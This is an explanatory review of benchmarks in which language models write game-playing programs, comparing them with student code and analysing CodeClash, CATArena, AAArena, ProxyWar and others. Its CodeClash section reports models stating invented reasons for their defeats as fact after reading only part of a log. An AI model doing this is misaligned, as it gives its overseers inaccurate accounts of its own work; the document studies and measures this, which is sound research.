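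The other two baselines also consider the rival. ModelOpponent keeps a list of the tasks its rival has won and estimates what the next one would cost the rival, assuming that the rival's vehicles are like its own. It then bids the higher of the two companies' marginal costs. In the example it would bid 30 for Task 2, which is far above its own cost but only ties with Blue. RiskSeeking is similar but starts from the average cost of made-up tasks and moves gradually towards its current marginal cost. This makes its early bids depend less on its vans still being empty, a crude version of Red's gamble on Task 1.

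The students wrote their programs for the 2020 course in two to three weeks, alongside their other work. Danassis and Goel took the top eight programs from that year's knockout tournament and four others that had won most often against the baselines. These may not have been the best twelve in the class, because a knockout can eliminate a strong program early if it meets a stronger one.

GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote two programs with each of five prompting methods. The main prompt contained the same information as the students' assignment, common mistakes the researchers had discussed with students in lab sessions, and a code template to fill in. It also allowed the models to ignore the suggested planning method if they had a better one. A different researcher wrote an alternative prompt. In the third method, GPT-5 rewrote the main prompt before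 the models received it.

The remaining two methods started from a program that a model had written with the main prompt. In self-play refinement, the researchers ran the program against itself, showed the model the scores and asked whether it would change anything. In the critic method, GPT-5 read the program and listed improvements, which the original model then made.

The researchers wanted to imitate how a student might use an LLM for the assignment, or how people without much technical knowledge "vibe code" by describing what they want and leaving the code to the model. The researchers ran the programs themselves and passed any error messages back to the model.

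### Code that ran and still went wrong

Before the tournament, Danassis and Goel tested the models on three simpler exercises without an auction. Students on the course had worked through similar stages. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, one student's course projects were a reactive agent, a deliberative agent and a centralised planner, ending with the auction agent.

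In the reactive exercise, a van drives from city to city, and whenever it finds a parcel it must deliver it immediately or lose the chance. A program can solve this with value iteration, a textbook method for calculating the long-run value of each choice. All four models wrote a correct program on the first try, apart from a few syntax errors that they fixed after seeing the error messages.

In the deliberative exercise, the program knows all the parcels in advance and uses A* search to find the shortest route. A* extends partial routes in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* always finds the shortest route. A tempting but inadmissible estimate adds up how far each parcel still has to travel. In the example with Red's van, this gives 20 + 20 = 40 km at the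 start, although one trip of 30 km delivers both parcels. An estimate that is too high can make A* put off exploring the shortest route and return a longer one.

The prompt asked several times for an admissible estimate, but every model except GPT-5 failed to provide one at first. One of Claude's programs started with an admissible estimate. When the researchers told Claude that the program's answer was not optimal, without saying why, Claude switched to an inadmissible estimate. In another case, they used the older GPT-4o as a critic. Claude could not fix the problems GPT-4o pointed out, but GPT-4o fixed them in Claude's code.

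DeepSeek R1's program ran about ten times faster than those of GPT-5 and Claude. Its A* search estimated the remaining distance with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities still to visit. Any route through those cities is at least as long as the tree, and the tree's length is often close to the true remaining distance, so A* can rule out bad routes sooner.

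Unit tests on small maps could have caught the A* errors, but the centralised exercise is harder to test. It requires a program to plan routes for several vehicles by stochastic local search, which starts with a plan and repeatedly tries small changes to it. Some programs used only one vehicle, although the prompt asked for the best possible plan. Profits ranged from 19% higher than those of a simple template program to 194% lower, which means the worst program lost almost as much money as the template earned.

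In the full auction game, the models again made few syntax errors, but their code had many semantic bugs, meaning that it ran but did the wrong thing. Some programs exceeded the time limit even though the template contained code for keeping to it. Others tried to load a parcel too heavy for the van, or never delivered a parcel they had won, sometimes because they took it off a full vehicle while replanning and did not assign it to another.

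Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek often failed to fix a bug even after 5 to 15 rounds of error messages, and the only remedy was to generate a new program. The researchers therefore had to generate considerably more than 40 programs to get 40 without known bugs. The scores of those 40 programs don't reflect this extra work, which would have taken an ordinary user a lot of time.

### The tournament

Danassis and Goel ran 12 tournaments, three on each of four simplified road maps, of Switzerland, France, Great Britain and the Netherlands. Every program met every other program twice in each tournament, and the two swapped companies for the second match so that neither would benefit from having better vans. With 57 programs this makes 57 × 56 = 3,192 matches per tournament and 38,304 in total. These are the win rates, averaged over the programs in each group:

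| Author of the programs | Programs | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 72.8% | 96.6% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 10 | 67.4% | 85.2% | 22.3% |
| EPFL laboratory (baselines) | 5 | 58.5% | 73.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 36.8% | 61.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 33.1% | 60.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 31.1% | 70.9% | 5.1% |

Four students' programs won more than 92% of their matches. The fifth student's program won 86.2%, and the best LLM program, which GPT-5 had refined after self-play, won 85.2%. Those two differed by about one match per tournament, which is less than either program's results varied between tournaments.

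Only seven of the 40 LLM programs ranked above ExpCostFixedBid, six by GPT-5 and one by DeepSeek R1. Five of the GPT-5 programs also ranked above RiskSeeking, the best baseline. Sixteen LLM programs ranked below Naive, which leaves one of its two vans unused.

Four of the 12 student programs also finished below ExpCostFixedBid, which won 68.9% of its matches. Honest won 45.2%, although it calculates the cost of each task and the fixed bid does not. This is probably because Honest ends a match with a profit close to zero, as in the example, so it loses to any rival that makes a modest profit. The fixed bid can make one because costs fall as the vans fill up. A van that already visits most of the cities can take one more parcel for very little, while the company keeps charging its original average.

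ExpCostFixedBid has no opponent model and never adjusts its bid to the task. A program that ranked below it may have had trouble with something more basic than predicting its rival, such as planning cheap routes or covering its own costs. Danassis and Goel conclude that people have an advantage in long-horizon planning, reasoning about opponents and strategic optimisation, but the win rates don't separate these abilities. An experiment could isolate bidding by giving every program the same route planner.

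The results show that valid programs can differ widely in strength. The researchers had tested all 40 LLM programs until they could find no more bugs, yet the programs' win rates ranged from 5.1% to 85.2%.

### Changes that made programs worse

In a further experiment, Danassis and Goel gave the winning student program's code to GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the best model in the tournament. They explained the game in the prompt, stressed the time limits and the need for efficient routes and good bids, and asked for any improvements needed to win. The new version ranked tenth, winning an average of 89.7 of its 112 matches per tournament, compared with 108.2 for the original.

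This was a single program, but the critic method points in the same direction. Programs from the main prompt won 53% of their matches on average, while programs that the models had revised on GPT-5's advice won 28%. The average fell for each of the four models. Gemini's fell furthest, from 61% and 57% for its two programs from the main prompt to 8% and 6% for its two revised programs. There were only eight programs per method, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the advice clearly did not help on average.

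GPT-5 Pro had to judge its changes by reading the code, whereas a programmer would normally play a new version against the old one and discard the new one if it lost. Agents can do better with more chances to test, at least on tasks without opponents. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) reports that coding agents improved several strong optimisation programs on training problems, including one based on a contest champion's program.

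Critics of benchmarks often worry that models have seen the answers in training. Danassis and Goel also conclude from the experiment that GPT-5 Pro had a winning answer in its prompt and was "still unable to utilize it". That conclusion is too strong, because the revised program won 80% of its matches, a higher share than eight of the ten programs that GPT-5 Thinking wrote without the student's code. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 Pro is a different version of the model, but it suggests that the student's code was of some use. The experiment shows that GPT-5 Pro could damage a good program, but it provides little evidence about whether a remembered solution would help.

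Such solutions were public, so the models could have trained on them. Ecosyste.ms dates the student's course projects mentioned above to September 2018, with the last changes in October 2019, and *IA epfl*, another public collection of code from the course, includes a solution to the auction exercise. Training on this kind of code would more likely have raised the models' scores than lowered them, so contamination is a poor explanation for their defeat.

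### Were the conditions fair?

The treatment of crashes favoured the models. The researchers debugged the LLM programs thoroughly but left the students' programs as they were, and a student program that crashed lost the match. Nine of the 12 student programs crashed, 425 times in total, and many of the crashes were simple time-outs. The program in fourth place crashed in 69 of its 1,344 matches and won 97.2% of the others, a slightly higher rate than the overall winner's. Another crashed in 184 matches, about one in seven. Fixing these faults would probably have widened the students' lead.

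Choosing the student programs by their past results, by contrast, favored the students. The 12 were among the more successful programs in their class, whereas the LLM programs only had to be free of known bugs. Even so, the students' average win rate was only about five points higher than GPT-5's. The rest of the class probably did worse than these 12, so a typical student's program may have been no better than a typical one by GPT-5. The tournament is good evidence for the narrower claim that the best students wrote programs that none of the four models matched in ten attempts.

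The students also had more time and better ways to learn from mistakes. They had two to three weeks, and they had already worked through simpler versions of the problem in the course. The collection *IA epfl* contains a script that runs tournaments between finished programs, so at least some students could check whether a change had helped. The models mostly received error messages, which reveal crashes but not bad bids.

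Only self-play refinement gave the models match results, and Danassis and Goel describe that feedback as weak compared with what models get in other coding benchmarks. A program that plays itself faces only its own style of bidding, and the model can't tell from the final scores which bids were too low. The researchers suggest letting models print intermediate results while a program runs, as a human developer would. The tournament therefore compares people who could practise with models that mostly could not. It fairly represents someone asking a chatbot for a program in 2025, but it is a poor measure of what the models could have done with more feedback.

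The results are less certain for models than for individual programs. Each program played 1,344 matches, and most programs' win counts varied by only about two to four between tournaments. But each model wrote just ten programs, and these could perform very differently even when the instructions were the same. GPT-5's two programs from the critic method won 75% and 22% of their matches, and DeepSeek R1's two from the main prompt won 71% and 12%. Across the 20 pairs of programs with the same model and method, the median difference in win rate was 18 percentage points, so a fair comparison of models has to average over several programs from each.

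This variation matters less for the comparison with the top students, because even the best of GPT-5's ten programs would have finished behind five students. But the averages for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek are within six points of one another. With ten programs each, their order could easily change if the researchers had the models write new ones.

The tournament also covers only one game, in one programming language, Java, and always with two companies. The four road maps vary the distances but not the rules or the skills required. Success in one game need not carry over to another. In CodeClash, the overall leader was rated well behind GPT-5 mini at poker.

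### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with models from 2026. *Cattle Trade* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence, using a card game in which players bluff, bid and bargain. The models choose their own moves, and some of their opponents are simple programs with fixed strategies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of its 28 games against mixed groups of opponents, more than any of the three coded players. None of the models kept track of the cards as well as the coded player that counts them, although their prompts contained the same information.

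Models can thus beat simple rules when they bid for themselves, but this doesn't show that they can write a program that does so.

Anyone can repeat the delivery tournament because Danassis and Goel have published the code, but a model trained since then may have seen the winning programs. Researchers could reduce this risk by changing the rules, for example so that three companies bid for each task, and then asking new students to write programs for the changed game.

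## Do models learn from their programs' defeats?

Programs in the delivery tournament could not change after a loss. In CodeClash, each program plays 15 rounds against the same opponent and can change between rounds. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) concluded that models adapt poorly. Their evidence on how models used the records of past games supports this fairly well, but their finding that models rarely win a round after losing one is much weaker support. Later benchmarks have measured improvement more directly. All eight models in CodeClash date from 2025.

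### How a CodeClash tournament works

Each tournament takes place in one arena. Both models start with the same folder, which holds the game's documentation, the software that runs matches, and a simple working program. The prompt describes the game in a few sentences, and the model has to find out the rest.

Each round begins with an edit phase, in which the model works on its folder through mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers only a command line. On each turn, the model writes a short explanation and one command, then reads the output. It has at most 30 turns and a budget of $1, which no model used up. In the competition phase, the two programs play each other 1,000 times in the arena, and the program that wins more games wins the round. The software then copies the game logs into both folders, and the next edit phase starts.

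A model has no memory of earlier rounds, so any plan, discovery about its rival or script for reading the logs is lost unless the model saves it in the folder. The prompt includes a warning about this and some ideas, such as building analysis tools and creating variants of the program to test. Except in one side experiment, models can't see each other's code.

In BattleSnake, snakes on a small grid try to outlive each other. In Core War, tiny programs share a block of memory and try to make each other crash. In Halite and RobotRumble, armies compete on a grid, and the other two arenas are poker and RoboCode. Eight models make 28 pairs, and each pair played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

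These are the Elo ratings of the top three models:

| Arena | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 1470 | 1339 | 1357 |
| Core War | 1641 | 1199 | 1348 |
| Halite | 1408 | 1522 | 1576 |
| Poker | 1248 | 1599 | 1277 |
| RoboCode | 1361 | 1409 | 1338 |
| RobotRumble | 1423 | 1293 | 1309 |
| All six together | 1389 | 1360 | 1343 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in three arenas, GPT-5 in two and o3 in one. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 29 points above GPT-5, which corresponds to winning about 54% of tournaments between the two. When Yang and colleagues resampled the tournaments 1,000 times and refitted the ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came first in about 90% of the samples.

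### What the models did with the logs

After losing a round, a model has many games to study. To find out how models used these games, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the edit phases and answer fixed questions about each.

GPT-5 judged whether each model's edits were grounded, meaning that something the model had seen could justify them. It received the commands and their outputs but not the model's own explanations, so a confident explanation could not sway it. For example, making a snake look for food sooner is a grounded edit if the model has found that the snake keeps starving. An edit is ungrounded if the model rewrites its strategy knowing only that its rival won 99% of the games. Six of the eight models made ungrounded edits in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Only the two Claude Sonnet models usually had evidence for their changes. Other models often read only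 the first lines of one log or calculated only the win rate of the last round.

Sparse logs partly explain why models struggled to learn from their defeats. Core War's logs record little more than the outcome of each match, and RoboCode's give a breakdown of scores, so in those arenas a model had to run its own test games to find out why it was losing.

An ungrounded edit can also be a good one. A model may have learned from its training data that a snake should stay out of small enclosed spaces, and add that rule without having seen its own snake die in one. Edits like this can help a model win without it learning from its defeats, which may be how o3 finished only 17 points behind GPT-5 despite having the least evidence for its edits.

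GPT-5 also checked whether models invented reasons for their defeats. Typically, a model that did so had read only the start of one log, stopping before the decisive moment, and then stated as fact why it had lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about the cause of a defeat in more than 17% of all rounds and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 made them in 34% of BattleSnake rounds. A low rate is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that never tries to explain its defeats can't invent an explanation.

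Claude Sonnet 4.5 validated its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, either with a unit test of the new behaviour or with practice games that the new version won, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one round in five. All of them had the match software in their folders and could have played the new version against the old one before submitting it.

Even 56% is probably too high, because GPT-5 was instructed to count a round as validated if the model had left its program unchanged, and such rounds became more common as tournaments went on. The same rule inflated the share of grounded edits.

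Trouble with the tools does not explain these habits. More than 85% of all commands ran successfully, and after a failed command the next one worked more than 80% of the time.

### How reliable was the judge?

Three of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen edit phases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 91% of cases on grounding, 88% on invented reasons and 94% on validation. Two judges who guess will also agree fairly often, so the paper gives Cohen's kappa as well, which corrects for luck:

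κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For grounding, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so κ = (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82. κ was 0.74 for invented reasons and 0.85 for validation. These scores are good by the usual conventions. The judge was weakest on invented reasons, where the human annotators also disagreed most with one another.

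When GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed about invented reasons, GPT-5 was slightly more likely than they were to report one. Yang and colleagues conclude that their rates are "if anything, conservative estimates", but the true rates are probably a little lower. GPT-5 also judged its own edit phases, and because the agreement figures cover all the models together, we can't tell from them whether it was lenient with itself.

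### Reading logs on request

Models can learn much more from game records when somebody tells them what to look for. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 programs from CodeClash tournaments, with their code hidden, covering every arena except Core War, five of the six. In each of five rounds, a model sees records of the hidden program playing 20 opponents and tries to write a program that behaves identically. The model can also write up to five opponents per round to provoke revealing behaviour.

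The score compares the two programs in the same game situations. If they choose the same action, the distance between them is 0, and if they choose completely different ones it is 1. Near misses get partial credit, so betting 90 chips where the hidden program bets 100 costs less than folding. Rahmani and colleagues report how much of the starting distance a model removes:

reduction = 1 − (lowest average distance in any round) / (average distance of the starter program)

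If the starter program has an average distance of 0.40 and the model's best attempt has 0.10, the reduction is 75%. GPT-5 achieved the largest reduction of the twelve models, 71.9%, and the open model gpt-oss-120b achieved the smallest, 33.8%. The later GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5 overall.

GPT-5 had the same scaffold and the same 30 turns per round in both benchmarks, yet in CodeClash most of its edits were not based on anything it had seen. It could evidently learn a lot from game records but usually didn't try to there. RevengeBench made this easier by giving the model a defined target and letting it measure how far its current program was from it. In CodeClash, a model has to decide for itself whether to read the logs and what to look for, and then use what it learns about its opponent to write a program that wins.

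### Folders full of old scripts

Since the folder is a model's only memory, its state could matter for learning. The number of files models created rose almost linearly over the 15 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament on average and GPT-5 created 21, while o3 created fewer than five. Most of these files were never used after the round in which they were created, including 18 per tournament for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 for GPT-5.

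Yang and colleagues show one folder from a BattleSnake tournament in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the last round, the folder held 52 files. Thirteen had names beginning with "analyze_", and most of those scripts did the same job on different logs. A single script that took the log's name as an input could have done that job.

There is no sign that the clutter made models lose games. The two models that created the most throwaway files also had the two highest ratings, and o3, which left little clutter, came third. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between win rates and how many files or lines a model changed, though eight models are too few to rule one out. This clutter differs from the erosion in SlopCodeBench, where the program's own code deteriorated. In CodeClash, most of the extra files were separate from the program, so they could waste a model's turns but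 could not slow down the program itself.

Yang and colleagues compared the ten BattleSnake programs that a model had written against the same opponent, one from each tournament, and found that they grew less alike with every round. For GPT-5, average similarity fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15. They interpret this as creativity and adaptation to the opponent. But arbitrary changes would also make the programs less alike, so the fall shows that models kept editing but is little evidence of whether the edits were any good.

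### Why one defeat predicts the next

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a defeat. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a defeat. After five defeats in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't reconsider a failing strategy.

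Part of the drop would occur even if every model adapted perfectly well, because a model mostly loses to opponents that are better than it is. Suppose a model beats half its opponents 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, and its chances never change. Its overall win rate is 70%. In 100 rounds against each half, it loses 5 to the weak opponents and 55 to the strong ones, so a defeat usually means that it is facing a strong opponent. Its chance of winning the next round is

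(5 × 0.95 + 55 × 0.45) / 60 ≈ 49%

The win rate has fallen by 21 points with no failure to adapt.

The real drop was larger, but more lopsided match-ups would also produce a larger drop. If a model wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 12% of rounds in the rest, it still wins 70% overall. It then wins 22% of the rounds that follow a defeat and 12% of those that follow five straight defeats. Lopsided tournaments were common. In most arenas, models tended to win either many or few of the 15 rounds. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time.

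A program that wins 55% of single games has about a 99.9% chance of winning most games in a round of 1,000. If neither model edited its code, the loser of one round would therefore lose almost every later one. Models instead won a quarter to a third of the rounds after a defeat, which means that edits often changed which program was better. This rate doesn't show whose edits were responsible, since the loser may have improved its program or the winner may have damaged its own with an untested change.

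The opponent also edits its program, so a losing model that improves at the same rate as its rival will keep losing even though it is learning. Researchers can separate learning from the opponent's strength by saving every version of every program and playing them all against the same set of opponents.

### Every version against the same field

*LLM Skirmish* (2026) tested this with a strategy game in which scripts build units and try to destroy the enemy's base. Five models from late 2025 played five-round tournaments and saw the results of their matches after each round. All 125 scripts, 25 per model, then played one another in 7,750 simulated matches. Between the first and last rounds, the average win rate of Claude Opus 4.5's scripts rose by 20 percentage points, GLM 4.7's by 16, GPT-5.2's by 7 and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 6.

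Gemini 3 Pro's win rate instead fell from 70% in the first round, the highest of any model, to 15% in later rounds. This 55-point fall exceeds the combined gains of the other four models. Gemini 3 Pro started with short, aggressive scripts, then loaded more of the match results into its context (the text a model can take into account at once) than any other model did. The organisers suspect that this overload degraded its work, but they did not test the idea by limiting what it read.

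Each model wrote only five scripts per round, and results varied widely from script to script. The win rates of Grok's scripts ranged from 6.5% to 75%, so its average gain of 6 points could easily be luck. The gains of Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.7 are better evidence of learning, though GLM's scripts also ranged from last place to the top quarter of the field.

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting models learn from each other's code. It has four games (Gomoku, Texas Hold'em poker, chess and bridge) and two tasks in which agents make existing code or algorithms run faster. Each agent writes a program in the first round. Before each of the next three rounds, it receives the match logs, the leaderboard and every other agent's source code. Six of the agents used the same minimal scaffold with different models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate group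 combined commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex with the best of those six.

Fu and colleagues measure starting strength and improvement separately. Starting strength is the average win rate of an agent's first program against the other first programs. To measure improvement, they play each version against all versions from all rounds, which gives one average win rate per round, and then fit a straight line through the four averages. The slope of the line is the improvement score. Averages of 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.65, for example, give a slope of 0.07, a gain of seven percentage points per round. Because the fit uses every round, one broken program affects the score less than it would affect a comparison of the first and last rounds.

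Of the six bare agents' 24 slopes in the four games, 12 are positive, 10 are negative and 2 are zero. Agents improved most often in Hold'em, where five of the six did. None improved in chess, and the five whose first programs scored anything all got worse. Claude's chess programs started with a win rate of 90% and lost about six points per round, while Gemini's Gomoku programs started at 25% and gained about 16. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve is distinct from the ability to write a good first program. They may be right, but a program that starts at 90% has much less room to rise than one that starts at 25%, which would weaken the link between starting win rate and improvement even if the two abilities were related.

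Most of the slopes are also small compared with the variation expected by chance. Each comes from a single sequence of four programs. In the delivery tournament, pairs of programs written by the same model from the same prompt differed by a median of 18 points. If CATArena's programs varied as much by chance, slopes of 0.08 in either direction would be common without any learning. Successive versions of one program probably vary less than that, so 0.08 is a rough upper estimate of the slopes chance would commonly produce. Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times and found that the agents' order stayed much the same, which supports the ranking more than the slopes.

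To find out what the peers' code contributed, they had each agent write its second program twice, once with the logs alone and once with the logs and everybody's code. These are the scores in Gomoku:

| Model | First program | Second, logs only | Second, logs and peers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Qwen | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Doubao | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| GPT | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
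| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

On one task, only Gemini's second program beat its first when agents had the logs alone, and only Claude's did when they could also read their rivals' programs. On the algorithm task, three agents improved in each condition. Over both tasks, agents improved in 4 of 12 cases in each condition, so neither kind of feedback reliably helped. Fu and colleagues say that most models rely mainly on their own logs to improve, but these figures show no advantage for logs alone.

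Agents failed in different ways. In Hold'em, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own approach and copied someone else's. In Gomoku, DeepSeek kept nearly the same program although it was losing. Others threw away both their own code and their rivals' and started again, with unstable results. Some agents succeeded, such as Claude in Hold'em, which studied the leading programs and then switched from a fixed formula to a strategy that reacts to how opponents bet.

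When Fu and colleagues extended Gomoku and the algorithm task to seven rounds, most of the gains came before the fourth round, and after that the agents' ranking hardly changed.

### Newer models and the best version so far

Nobody seems to have published CodeClash ratings for 2026 models. The nearest substitute is AAArena, a Tsinghua University benchmark that Kaisen Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) released in October in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (CodeClash was led by a different Yang, John Yang). AAArena uses 12 games from the university's annual programming contest and a fixed pool of programs that people wrote for the contest. The paper tests seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

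An agent in AAArena has 128 credits for test matches, one per opponent, and gets a detailed replay of each match. It also gets 16 full evaluations, which play its current program against the whole pool and return a rating. It works in one long session and decides when to use the credits and evaluations. Its final score is the rating of its best version, so testing an edit that makes the program worse uses up an evaluation but doesn't lower the score.

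These rules fix several of CodeClash's problems. The opponents never change and every evaluated version has a rating, so an agent can use the ratings to check whether an edit helped. Kaisen Yang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3's runs and found that edits still often made programs worse. The model reached the top of the pool in four games, improved overall but with setbacks in five, and made little progress after its first few versions in the other three.

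GLM-5.3's run in the game Dorado shows how a model can learn when it has good feedback. Players send heroes to mine gold and use the gold to strengthen them. Several heroes at one mine produce no more than the best of them would alone. Over several versions of its program, GLM-5.3 stopped counting dead miners as present, spread the living ones over different mines, and tracked when each mine was open. It then concentrated upgrades on two heroes, which raised the program's rating by 148 points in one step. Two other ideas, a team of four heroes and constant use of one special ability, dropped the program below its starting rank, and GLM-5.3 went back to its best version.

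Keeping the best of 16 versions would produce some apparent progress even if the programs were unrelated. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4, of them would set a record by beating all earlier ones. GLM-5.3 set at least eight records in Dorado, four of them in consecutive evaluations. That is hard to explain unless some useful changes accumulated, though the researchers picked this run as their case study, and it is one of the more successful ones.

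They also tested whether detailed feedback matters by giving GLM-5.3 either full replays of its test matches or only whether it had won. It received its ratings from the full evaluations in both cases.

| Game | Rating with replays | Rating with results only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2236 | 1710 | 526 |
| AntWar | 1119 | 881 | 238 |
| Miracle | 1528 | 1461 | 67 |

Programs built with replays did better than those built with bare results in all three games, and in Pacman the gap is large enough that the program built with replays should win about 95% of its games against the other. The results in AntWar and Miracle are less certain. In the main experiment, under what appear to be the same conditions as the runs with replays, GLM-5.3 had a median rating of 1464 in AntWar and 1437 in Miracle. So runs with identical feedback can differ by 345 points in AntWar and 91 in Miracle,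 which is more than the gap between replays and bare results.

The same variation casts doubt on a finding about learning from other players. GLM-5.3 ranked 15th in Miracle after studying replays of other players' matches, compared with 26th in the main experiment, where it studied its own. Kaisen Yang and colleagues suggest that other players' experience can help an agent improve after it has plateaued. But the run with replays in the table above, which also used the agent's own matches, ranked 15th too. In AntWar, GLM-5.3 did better with its own matches.

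More feedback of the same kind helped little. The researchers tripled the number of test matches and evaluations in GLM-5.3's runs on four games where it had struggled. Its best rating rose by 140 points in one game and by 50 in another. In the other two, it produced no better version in 32 further evaluations.

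## Can models' programs handle an opponent?

When a model revises its program using feedback from matches, a rising win rate doesn't prove that the model has learned to understand its opponents. The program may simply be searching faster or wasting fewer moves. Researchers have studied the role of opponents more directly by comparing test scores with tournament results and by varying what a model knows about its opponent.

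### Passing the tests and winning the games

*ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) tests the same model-written programs first with unit tests and then in tournaments. It covers 18 models released between September 2024 and June 2025. Four of the nine games are single-player puzzles (Sudoku, a maze, the number puzzle 2048 and the Tower of Hanoi). Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Snake have two players, and Texas Hold'em poker has several. In each of five rounds, every model wrote a new Python program for every game, for a total of 45 per model.

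Each program first had to pass tests of its structure, basic moves, handling of particular game situations, such as an all-in bet in poker, and behaviour in unusual conditions. When a program failed, the model received the error messages and could revise the code up to three times. Programs that passed went on to the tournament, where TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, estimated each one's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Peng and colleagues ranked programs by the skill estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a program could not rank high on a few lucky wins. For the puzzles, they treated each comparison of programs' results on the same task as a match.

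These are the results for eight of the models. The average place is the mean of a model's places in the nine games, where 1 is best and 18 worst:

| Model | Tests passed by first drafts | Average place | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 6.8 | 38.8% |
| Codex Mini | 96.7% | 8.4 | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 9.1 | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 6.9 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.4% | 5.2 | 31.2% |
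| DeepSeek R1 | 87.9% | 7.9 | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 85.8% | 12.2 | 13.4% |
| Magistral Small | 81.1% | 11.1 | 19.7% |

Peng and colleagues call their test score pass@1, but it is more lenient than HumanEval's pass@1 because it counts individual tests passed, not programs that pass every test. The published percentages imply 365 tests per model. Of these, 115 check only the program's structure and 30 check its game logic, so a program that plays badly can still score above 90%.

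To compare the order of the models on the tests with their order in the tournaments, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Peng and colleagues report ρ = 0.23 and conclude that test scores do not predict competition results.

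The results tables from Peng and colleagues suggest closer agreement between test scores and tournament results. Ordering the models by average place gives a ρ of about 0.62, and ordering them by matches won gives 0.45. Peng and colleagues may have combined the games differently. They also describe o3-mini, which had the highest test score, as mid-tier in the tournaments, although only DeepSeek R1 won a larger share of its matches. ρ is about 0.66 for the four puzzles and about 0.49 for the five games with opponents. With 18 models, any of these values could easily be off by 0.3. Test scores therefore probably give some indication of playing strength, though perhaps less when there is an opponent.

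Some of that information only reflects validity, since a program that never passes its tests can't win. Six models got all their programs into the tournaments, yet their win rates ranged from 21.0% to 38.8%.

In Sudoku, GPT-4.1's program used two standard ways to reduce guessing. It started with the cell that had the fewest possible digits and tried the digit that restricted other cells least. DeepSeek R1's program went through the empty cells in order and tried every digit that fitted. GPT-4.1's program was nearly 28 times slower because the extra bookkeeping took more time in Python than it saved. Both methods were sound, but DeepSeek R1 had an average place of 1.4 in Sudoku and GPT-4.1 had 14.8.

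ProxyWar provides less evidence about whether a program can work out how its opponent plays. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Reversi, a program can do well by searching ahead and assuming that the other side will always make its best move. Predicting how a particular opponent will play helps in poker, and the models' poker rankings correlated only weakly with their rankings in games without hidden information (ρ = 0.28). DeepSeek R1 had an average place of 3.4 in poker and 12.2 in tic-tac-toe. Peng and colleagues attribute the leading models' poker results to better opponent modelling, but a program that only calculated its odds well could have produced the same results. The tournaments also included no human-written programs.

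### Reading the opponent's code

If models struggle with opponents because they know too little about them, showing them the opponent's code should help. CodeClash normally hides that code, but in a side experiment, Yang and colleagues gave three models a read-only copy of their opponent's latest code before each round of editing. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code |
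|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | 52.9% |

The paper's main text places this experiment in Core War, but an appendix places it in Halite. The win rates fit Halite, where GPT-5 is the higher rated of the top two models. In Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 442 points above GPT-5 and should beat it in more than nine of ten tournaments.

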